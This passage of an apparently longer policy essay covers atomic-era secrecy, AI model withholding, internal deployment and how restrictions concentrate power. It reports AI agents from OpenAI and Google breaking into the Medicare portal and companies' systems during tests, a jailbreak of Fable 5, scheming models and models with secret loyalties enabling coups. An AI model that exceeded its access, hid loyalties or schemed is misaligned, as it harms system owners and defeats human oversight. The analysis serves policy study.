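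The secrecy also hurt the Allies. British scientists didn't have the American graphite measurement either, and they followed the French in preferring heavy water. The American programme spent two years without considering a bomb that used fast neutrons, although a slow-neutron bomb would have fizzled. British scientists knew this and sent a copy of their main study to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied, according to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). A badly run committee was mostly to blame, but secrecy also kept the American scientists from knowing there was a report to ask for.

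### What the silence gave away

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through foreign scientific journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. Breit's committee had kept the results from being published. Flerov concluded from the missing articles that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

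It is hard to say how much the letter mattered. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the period, dates the start of Stalin's small weapons programme to late 1942 or early 1943 and attributes it to both his scientists' urging and reports from his spies. A Soviet agent in London had passed on a summary of the main British study in September 1941, so the letter probably confirmed what Soviet intelligence already suspected.

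Another secret got out because officials deleted a sentence. In August 1945 the US government published an account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, partly to show scientists what they could now discuss. The first version had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor, but officials cut it from the next version. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two line by line, and the missing sentence alerted them to the problem.

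An AI company can give itself away in the same way. If its researchers suddenly stop publishing on a subject, rivals may guess that it is important. The company can avoid this by withholding papers before anybody expects them, or by withholding so many that no single gap stands out, but both methods hide other work along with the dangerous result.

### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress made secrecy the legal default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel to generate power, unless the commission released it. D'Agostino (2021), in an article on the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, explains that lawmakers believed the bomb was unlike any earlier danger and needed its own kind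 of law.

According to Physics World, Wellerstein points out that the Act's wording allowed an extreme reading in which information about nuclear weapons could be "born secret", whoever discovered it and wherever they worked. Under that reading, someone with no access to government files could break the law by publishing their own idea.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had never seen Restricted Data. The lawsuit was a strong hint that he had got something right, and Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether officials leaked the secret themselves by trying to suppress the article. The government eventually dropped the case.

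The rules also slowed research that had little to do with weapons. The government kept work on controlled fusion, which scientists hoped would generate electricity, classified until the late 1950s. When American scientists shared results with foreign colleagues in Geneva, "the Russians had more to teach us than we them", a physicist recalls in Inference. Secrecy had kept the commission from learning that it did not have the lead it was protecting. The commission later concealed a study of how bad a reactor accident could be.

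### How much time atomic secrecy bought

The strongest defence of nuclear secrecy is that it kept the bomb from dangerous governments for a while. A published method can't be withdrawn, so even an uncertain delay may justify serious drawbacks. There is good evidence that publication helped rivals. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), a Soviet proposal for a bomb, relied mainly on research papers from abroad.

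The size of the delay is much harder to establish. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the American monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, so without leaks the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951. These estimates show how much longer perfect secrecy would have delayed the test, but not how much the leaky secrecy of the 1940s delayed it.

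Several facts suggest that knowledge was not the main obstacle to building a bomb. The Soviet programme was short of uranium, and uranium captured in Germany let it start its first reactor about a year earlier. Stalin expanded the programme immediately after Hiroshima, which revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952. Secrecy probably explains less of these delays than money, factories and political will do.

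Germany is the most interesting case because the withheld carbon measurement might have changed its choices. But Soviet physicists published work on graphite and heavy water during the same period, and Ord finds no sign that the programmes that needed this work noticed it. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to overlook. Germany also never committed the resources a bomb required. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns against treating Germany's failure as proof that secrecy worked, since German officials might have had information and not believed it.

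The record suggests that secrecy delays rivals by perhaps a few years at most, with a wide margin of error. Ord concludes that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, would let key AI ideas escape within about two months to two years. A developer that planned to build powerful AI in secret and make it safe afterwards might find rivals close behind before it had finished the safety work.

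Soviet spies who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium and the industry to make it, but a thief who steals AI weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The history of atomic secrets therefore understates the value of guarding weights, though it gives little reason to expect that a company can keep a research idea secret for long.

### Withholding Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at attacking computer systems. Joshua Rudd, the general who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to an essay by Andrea Miotti in Persuasion. The Trump administration responded with an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. Anthropic later released a scaled-back version, Fable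 5, to the public, but an export order in June forced the company to disable both models.

Anthropic withheld the model but announced what it could do. This warned defenders and officials without giving attackers the model. If the company had also hidden the capability, the government would have had less reason to start its reviews, and the owners of vulnerable systems would have had no reason to hurry to fix them.

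Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, so independent researchers could not check its claims or look for faults that its own staff had missed. Sceptics of those claims could point to OpenAI's needless caution over GPT-2. Rudd's remark is better evidence than Anthropic's description of Mythos, because the National Security Agency wasn't selling it. But Miotti, who is campaigning for a ban, quotes the remark without saying how the test was run.

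Holding a model back also gains only as much time as rivals need to build an equal one, and Bostrom estimates the leaders' advantage at a few months. That time is useful if someone uses it to fix software. If nobody tells the software's maker about a security flaw that Mythos can find in April, the flaw will still be there in September, and by then another company's model may find it too.

### Models that stay inside the company

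Companies use their models internally before selling them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect it to become more common. A developer may gain more from using a model that can do AI research than from selling it, because rivals could buy it too. The company that is furthest ahead could use its best model to extend its lead and never release it.

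Outsiders would then know little about the most capable systems. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own aims, a behaviour called scheming. If a company used such a model to help develop its successors, the model could pass on its faults or gain access to more computing power, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice. They also fear that a company could quietly gain so much power this way that democratic governments could no longer check it.

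A 2025 paper acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether companies applied weaker safety checks to internal models. Some emerged in 2026. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual protections. Testers often have a good reason to remove safeguards, because they want to learn the worst a model can do. But models tested this way need to be properly isolated, and a good reason for removing safeguards doesn't prevent harm if the isolation fails.

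Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", in which a company would describe a powerful model's capabilities, test results and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. The weights and any dangerous methods would stay secret. Laws on pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous germs already restrict laboratory work long before any product is sold. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union. They concluded that most definitions of "deploy" could cover internal use, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

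Rules like these could do harm if officials leaked what they learned or were slow to respond. Safety testing requires using the model, so a company that had to wait for approval before using a new system would find its faults later. If it only had to tell an agency that the model exists, it would avoid most of this delay.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got past the site's controls, read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

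By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 1 September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agency passed it to the national cyber agency on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September.

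| Who did not yet know | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| The Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The public | 19 to 23 September | 4 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so faster disclosure rules alone could not have removed that part. OpenAI needed better monitoring, and so did Services Australia, which had not noticed the intrusion either. The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But a company can tell a victim that something may be wrong before it finishes investigating, and in July OpenAI had told Hugging Face about the break-in there within a day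 of noticing it.

The government also managed the news. The released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

The damage appears to have been small. The agent saw combined statistics and internal file names, and investigators found no sign that it had reached anyone's personal records. The delay was riskier than the intrusion, because the weakness that let the agent in stayed open to anyone else who found it. Google, like OpenAI, was slow to disclose an intrusion. On 18 September it admitted that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

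There is no evidence that OpenAI kept quiet out of fear of AI. Embarrassment, legal caution and confusion about whom to contact would each explain the delay. But fear of AI could lengthen such delays in future by making it riskier to admit a mistake. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Both this and the prison terms in the American bill to ban superintelligence could discourage companies from admitting mistakes.

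OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. Prosecuting the company for what it found may discourage others from searching, but doing nothing may lead them to take less care. One answer is to punish late reporting more heavily than the accident itself. OpenAI would then have been punished mainly for the 29 days when it knew about the breach and Australia did not. Some industries go further and protect people who report promptly.

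## How restrictions put control in fewer hands

A rule that limits who may build or use advanced AI also determines who still can. Power is concentrated when so few people control advanced AI that nobody else can check them. Most restrictions don't come close to causing this. If a rule drives 50 of 100 companies out of a market, 50 competitors remain. The danger is greater when a field already has only a few leading developers, and when the officials who grant permission gain from refusing it.

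### Licences that only large firms can afford

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Researchers, some of them at leading AI companies, had just proposed safety standards for frontier models and said a regulator might enforce them through licences.

Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't rule out every harmful use. If the law demands a safe model, the developer can comply only by keeping the full version in-house and selling limited access to it. The developer's staff, and any government with influence over them, can still retrain the full version, remove its refusals and run it at any scale, while everyone else gets the restricted service. Howard feared that this gap would undo the spread of knowledge and power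 that began with the Enlightenment, and he preferred rules on harmful uses rather than on the models themselves.

A fixed licensing cost also weighs more heavily on small companies. If a licence takes $20 million of testing, lawyers and staff, a company with $1 billion of revenue spends 2% of it on the licence, while a company with $50 million spends 40%. Europe's data protection law, enforced from 2018, had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of the year the overall effect had faded, though it persisted in advertising.

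Lawmakers can largely avoid the cost problem by putting the strictest duties on companies that can easily afford the paperwork. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves them for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Howard's point about access would hold even if licences were free. The best answer is that rules on use come too late if a single misuse can kill millions of people, because there may be nobody left to sue and little point in prosecuting anyone.

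### Approval for models and their users

The government can also control who gets the strongest models without restricting who develops them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

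The test for covered models is classified, so outsiders can't check why the NSA includes one model and leaves out another. But the order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so approved users don't have to be giant companies.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. That clause limits only the order, and officials had other powers, one of which they used ten days later.

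### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked requests on subjects such as hacking and biology, while a small group of organisations that defend computer systems received Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A legal analysis in the National Law Review called the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

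According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers describing a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested the exploit on eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process.

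Almost all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had strong reasons to make the order look unnecessary. Still, officials seem unlikely to have agreed so quickly to restore the model if they had found a severe danger. General alarm was reasonable, since Mythos had shown in April how well such a model could attack computers, but the evidence for this particular recall looks weak.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had used the earlier Mythos programme, but at first a smaller group of American organisations got the new model back. The government lifted all controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

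Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding work. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff, computing power for testing, and copies of its threat reports before publication.

Businesses whose automated work had stopped mid-task switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). This helped China, the country that export controls usually target. The order itself did little to concentrate power, because customers could easily switch to a good substitute.

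The way officials used their discretion is more worrying. They acted without a hearing or a published standard, and nobody outside the talks knew what would satisfy them. Even after the reversal, it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to deal with access by foreigners, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had received no such order, but it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

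One of Anthropic's co-founders met Lutnick in person during the negotiations, which a start-up with ten employees probably could not have arranged. Case-by-case approval therefore favours large companies, even when it is first used to punish one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a formal process instead.

### The Pentagon and a supplier with conditions

Before Fable 5 could return, the Pentagon and the NSA had to agree. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months.

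In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This let the department drop Anthropic's products and tell contractors to stop using them in military work.

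Anthropic sued twice, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns what an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the law behind the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the second law doesn't require the government to show hostile intent. The department had skipped a procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority thought the mistake did no harm.

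According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in combat.

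That is a serious argument, because a company that can veto a lawful military operation has power over an elected government, and voters did not choose its managers. But the department could have protected itself by buying from another company. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Telling other contractors not to use Claude went further and made refusal expensive. With eight suppliers, no single company controls military AI, but each knows that the other seven could replace it if it set conditions.

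Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a similar concern in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asking whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse a rehearing, Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), the legal writer Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

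This dispute began over the terms of a contract and had little to do with fear of an AI catastrophe. It is good evidence of how much power governments already have over AI companies, but weak evidence that fear gives them that power.

Fear could still concentrate control if it led a government to restrict civilian AI but exempt its own forces. The European Union's AI Act already leaves out systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption does limited harm while civilian work continues, but Bostrom warns that under a pause, AI work could shift into the exempt programmes. Judges tend to defer to the military on such programmes. The two conditions Anthropic asked for concern the uses that outsiders would find hardest to see.

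### One project instead of several

A government could also merge frontier development into a single national project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. People who fear accidents may also like the idea, because a single project has no domestic rival to race and so can spend longer on safety, and because the government would have only one set of model weights to guard.

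The next month Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research group, examined the question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They found the effect on racing unclear, because merging Western projects would end the race between them, but China might respond to an openly national programme by speeding up. They were also unsure about the effect on security, because a single project would attract heavier attacks. The effect on power was much clearer, because several projects can watch one another, compete for customers and offer the government a choice, while a single project faces few checks. Mostly for that reason, they tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake, and they called for more research.

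Whether one AI project is safer than several depends partly on how likely its owners are to abuse their monopoly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five independent projects each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. A single project has a 5% risk, but if it avoids catastrophe, there is some chance *a* that its owners abuse their monopoly, for instance by taking over the government. Things then go well with probability 0.95 × (1 − *a*). This equals 0.95⁵ when 1 − *a* = 0.95⁴, which makes *a* about 18.5%. The single project is safer than five only if *a* is below that figure.

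The figure shifts a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Risk with five projects | Break-even chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Half of each project's risk comes from flaws that all five share | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| The single project works more slowly, which cuts its risk of catastrophe to 2% | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| The single project races a foreign rival, which raises its risk to 10% | 22.6% | 14.0% |
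| With five projects, there is also a 10% chance that one pulls ahead and abuses its power | 30.4% | 26.7% |

Shared flaws seem likely, because AI companies use similar methods, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text. Extra projects then add less risk, which is a reason to have several. The last row favours a single project, because competition between companies doesn't guarantee against abuse either.

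The calculation also assumes that all five projects reach the dangerous stage. If the first to succeed could protect everyone from the others' mistakes, the risk would be closer to 5% than to 22.6%, and a monopoly would have almost no advantage. The calculation treats both disasters as equally bad, too. Someone who thought a dictatorship half as bad as a catastrophe would accept up to a 37% chance of abuse, but they might be overlooking how long a dictatorship with superintelligence could last.

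The longer a single project runs, the greater the risk of abuse, because an honest director may hand it to a dishonest successor. If the chance of abuse is 2% a year, the cumulative chance passes 18.5% in a little over ten years. A single project is easier to defend as a temporary measure, but its directors would have plenty of reasons to keep it going.

### How a few people could seize a country

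The 18.5% is harder to dismiss if advanced AI makes abuse on that scale much easier, as Davidson and Hadshar, with Lukas Finnveden, argued it could in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025).

People who try to seize power illegally have always needed help. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can leak it and workers can strike. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

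Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. A developer, or someone inside the company, could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests and then act on that loyalty after governments and armies had adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities that matter for a coup, such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy, while everyone else used weaker models.

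Restrictions can worsen the last two. A company that faces little outside inspection can hide a loyalty more easily. A ban on public release that lets the company or the government keep using the system creates the gap in access almost by definition. Howard worried about the same gap in 2023, in more general terms.

Nobody has carried out such a coup. Today's models still make mistakes that would matter in an operation with no second chance, and taking physical control of a city would need large numbers of dependable machines or people. The argument is a forecast about more capable systems, and it is mainly useful for identifying which arrangements would be dangerous. The proposed safeguards are for developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties, for governments to buy from several suppliers, and for powerful capabilities to be shared with several independent bodies so that no one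 person or office has sole access. A national project could adopt some of these safeguards, for example by giving Congress, the courts and outside auditors access to its strongest systems and to the records of how staff use them.

### Enforcers with wide powers

Somebody also has to enforce the restrictions. The cabinet department that Sanders and Casar propose would have broad powers over developers, but Congress would at least have to create it and could amend the law later.

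The body that the United States actually set up in 2026 has a weaker legal basis. In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising "four layers of controls and audits", including reviews by outside auditors and their own boards. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton and three other officials lead it and report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

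The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that the force would not tolerate late incident reports, but they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027. The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in AI cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

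So far this looks more like too little regulation than tyranny. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has called it only "morally binding". But informal power can be hard for the companies to resist, because they depend on the same government for export decisions, military contracts and access to approved customers. Emil Michael, who is building the system through which they will report breaches and hacks, is a senior official in the department that excluded Anthropic. A company might reasonably worry about who will read its report of an embarrassing incident.

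Trump has repeatedly dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He gave the new force the job of keeping America in the lead. A government can take control of AI for rivalry and prestige, whatever it thinks of the danger. Public alarm still helped it do so, since calls for guardrails were growing before the September meeting, and frightened people often let such bodies go unchecked.

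### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the strongest philosophical case for wide enforcement powers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

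One of his examples is an alternate history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. A police system that stopped 99% of them would still leave 80.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from committing terrible acts, the world can't reliably solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to do harm. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output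 lasting more than a decade.

Two of the possible remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global government. To show what the first might involve, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone on Earth wears a device that constantly streams video and sound. AI scans the recordings for signs of danger and alerts officers. He didn't recommend building this, but he claimed that the hypothesis gives some reason to strengthen surveillance and global government, though other considerations might outweigh it.

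The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a world state that everybody had to obey would probably increase the total risk. Governments have come closer than anyone else to Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world state would have reason to hunt down dissenters to stay in power, and there would be no other country to flee to and no rival to overthrow it.

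The essay also argues that dangerous technologies usually have antidotes, such as better vaccines against engineered germs. A regulator that slows all technology delays the antidotes too. Rules can even leave a technology to the people most likely to misuse it. If governments banned a cheap way of enriching uranium with lasers, companies that make reactor fuel would obey, but North Korea would not.

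If a weapon and its antidote come out of the urn one at a time in random order, the weapon arrives first half the time. If researchers draw both together, the weapon never arrives alone, so the essay favours having many people explore at once. But an antidote also has to be delivered. A virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one by one, so a virus could kill people for a year even if its vaccine was discovered on the same day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this contrast between viruses and vaccines in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to show how rapid AI progress could favour attackers.

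The two sides disagree mainly about how many people could cause a catastrophe. If only large states and companies could, a treaty with inspections at a few hundred sites may be enough, without surveillance of private citizens. If anyone with a laptop could, near-total surveillance or very strong defences would be necessary. Frontier training is still closer to the first case, but open-weight models and cheaper training are moving it towards the second, which is an argument for acting while modest powers would still work.

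### Unregulated competition concentrates power too

Advocates of strong rules reply that leaving AI companies alone won't keep power spread out. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can compete even without licensing rules. The more important question is what happens if AI starts to do most AI research.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, think automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Better AI systems would produce still better ones, and the gains might outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Whether they do depends on how much each increase in research effort speeds up progress. Estimates from past data suggest progress would accelerate. If nothing else got in the way, it would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation.

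An intelligence explosion would make small leads matter more. If the leading company's pace rose tenfold before its rival's did, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Competitors, courts and legislatures can check a powerful company only while it can't vastly out-think them, and Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a company do that. They also say the evidence is preliminary. A shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the explosion, and AI abilities might spread quickly enough to keep power balanced.

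If they are right, a lack of rules could produce the same monopoly as a national project, but one controlled by unelected owners and built largely out of sight. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring frontier companies to report how far they have automated their research, how quickly their systems are improving and what incidents have occurred internally. Independent auditors would also see the reports.

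Such reporting rules apply only to the few largest developers and place no burden on start-ups. They also give outsiders information that only insiders now have, which weakens the insiders' monopoly on it. Licences and approved-user lists tend to do the opposite, because they reduce access for everyone except insiders. Officials could misuse what they learn from the reports, for example by passing one company's methods to a favoured rival. Sending the same reports to auditors outside the government would make such misuse easier to notice, but it would also make a leak more likely, because more people would see the methods.

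## Why frightened people defer to authority

A few officials or companies can control AI only while voters, legislators and customers go along with it. Most people can't test a model or read a classified finding, so they have to rely on somebody else's judgement. They are deferring when they accept that judgement without the means or the will to check it. Experiments suggest that fear makes people more willing to defer and that this effect is usually small and temporary, but the powers they hand over can last much longer.

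### A frightening message during the pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect during COVID-19, using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. The researchers also ran an experiment in March and April 2020 within a survey of 13,352 people in seven countries. In every country except China, a random half of the participants learned how quickly infections multiply, saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and read how social distancing could help. All the participants then answered questions about their fears and about government.

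The researchers report the effect of raising fear by one standard deviation, enough to make a typical person more frightened than about 84% of people. Their material raised fear by only 0.128 of a standard deviation, enough to move that person to about the 55th percentile. Multiplying the reported effect by 0.128 gives the shift that the material caused.

| View | Average without the material | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more fear | Shift the material caused |
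|---|---|---|---|
| Would give up own rights in a crisis | 72% | +16 points | +2.0 points |
| Would accept government control of the media in a crisis | 60% | +21 points | +2.7 points |
| Would suspend democratic procedures in a crisis | 45% | +14 points | +1.8 points |
| Approval of a strong leader who needn't bother with elections (1 to 4) | 2.67 | +0.66 | +0.08 |
| Approval of experts deciding instead of the government (1 to 4) | 2.91 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
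| Approval of democracy (1 to 4) | 3.27 | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column better shows the effect of one alarming message. The column before it may indicate the effect of a severe crisis, but it extrapolates far beyond the fear that the experiment produced. The result for suspending democratic procedures also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Fear had no measurable effect on support for closing borders or confining people to their homes. It also did not make people think less of democracy in general, although they became more willing to set parts of it aside.

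The material frightened people but also explained why restrictions work, so it may have persuaded some of them by argument. To separate the two effects, Alsan and colleagues also compared people's answers as weekly deaths rose and fell in their regions. By this method, an increase in fear of one standard deviation made people 10.5 points more willing to give up their own rights and 22.9 points more willing to suspend democratic procedures. A rise in local deaths gives people no new argument for restrictions, so fear probably explains much of the effect.

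A simple comparison of worried and calm people would have hidden part of this. The most worried people were slightly less supportive of a strong leader than everyone else, perhaps because people who take public threats seriously also tend to value democratic procedure. Polls that compare people who do and don't fear AI have the same weakness.

Willingness to give up rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry declined. It also fell in an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies, when Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*) told some of them how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those people also became more worried about losing rights for good, but their support for democratic procedures in general did not rise.

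### Terrorism and trust in leaders

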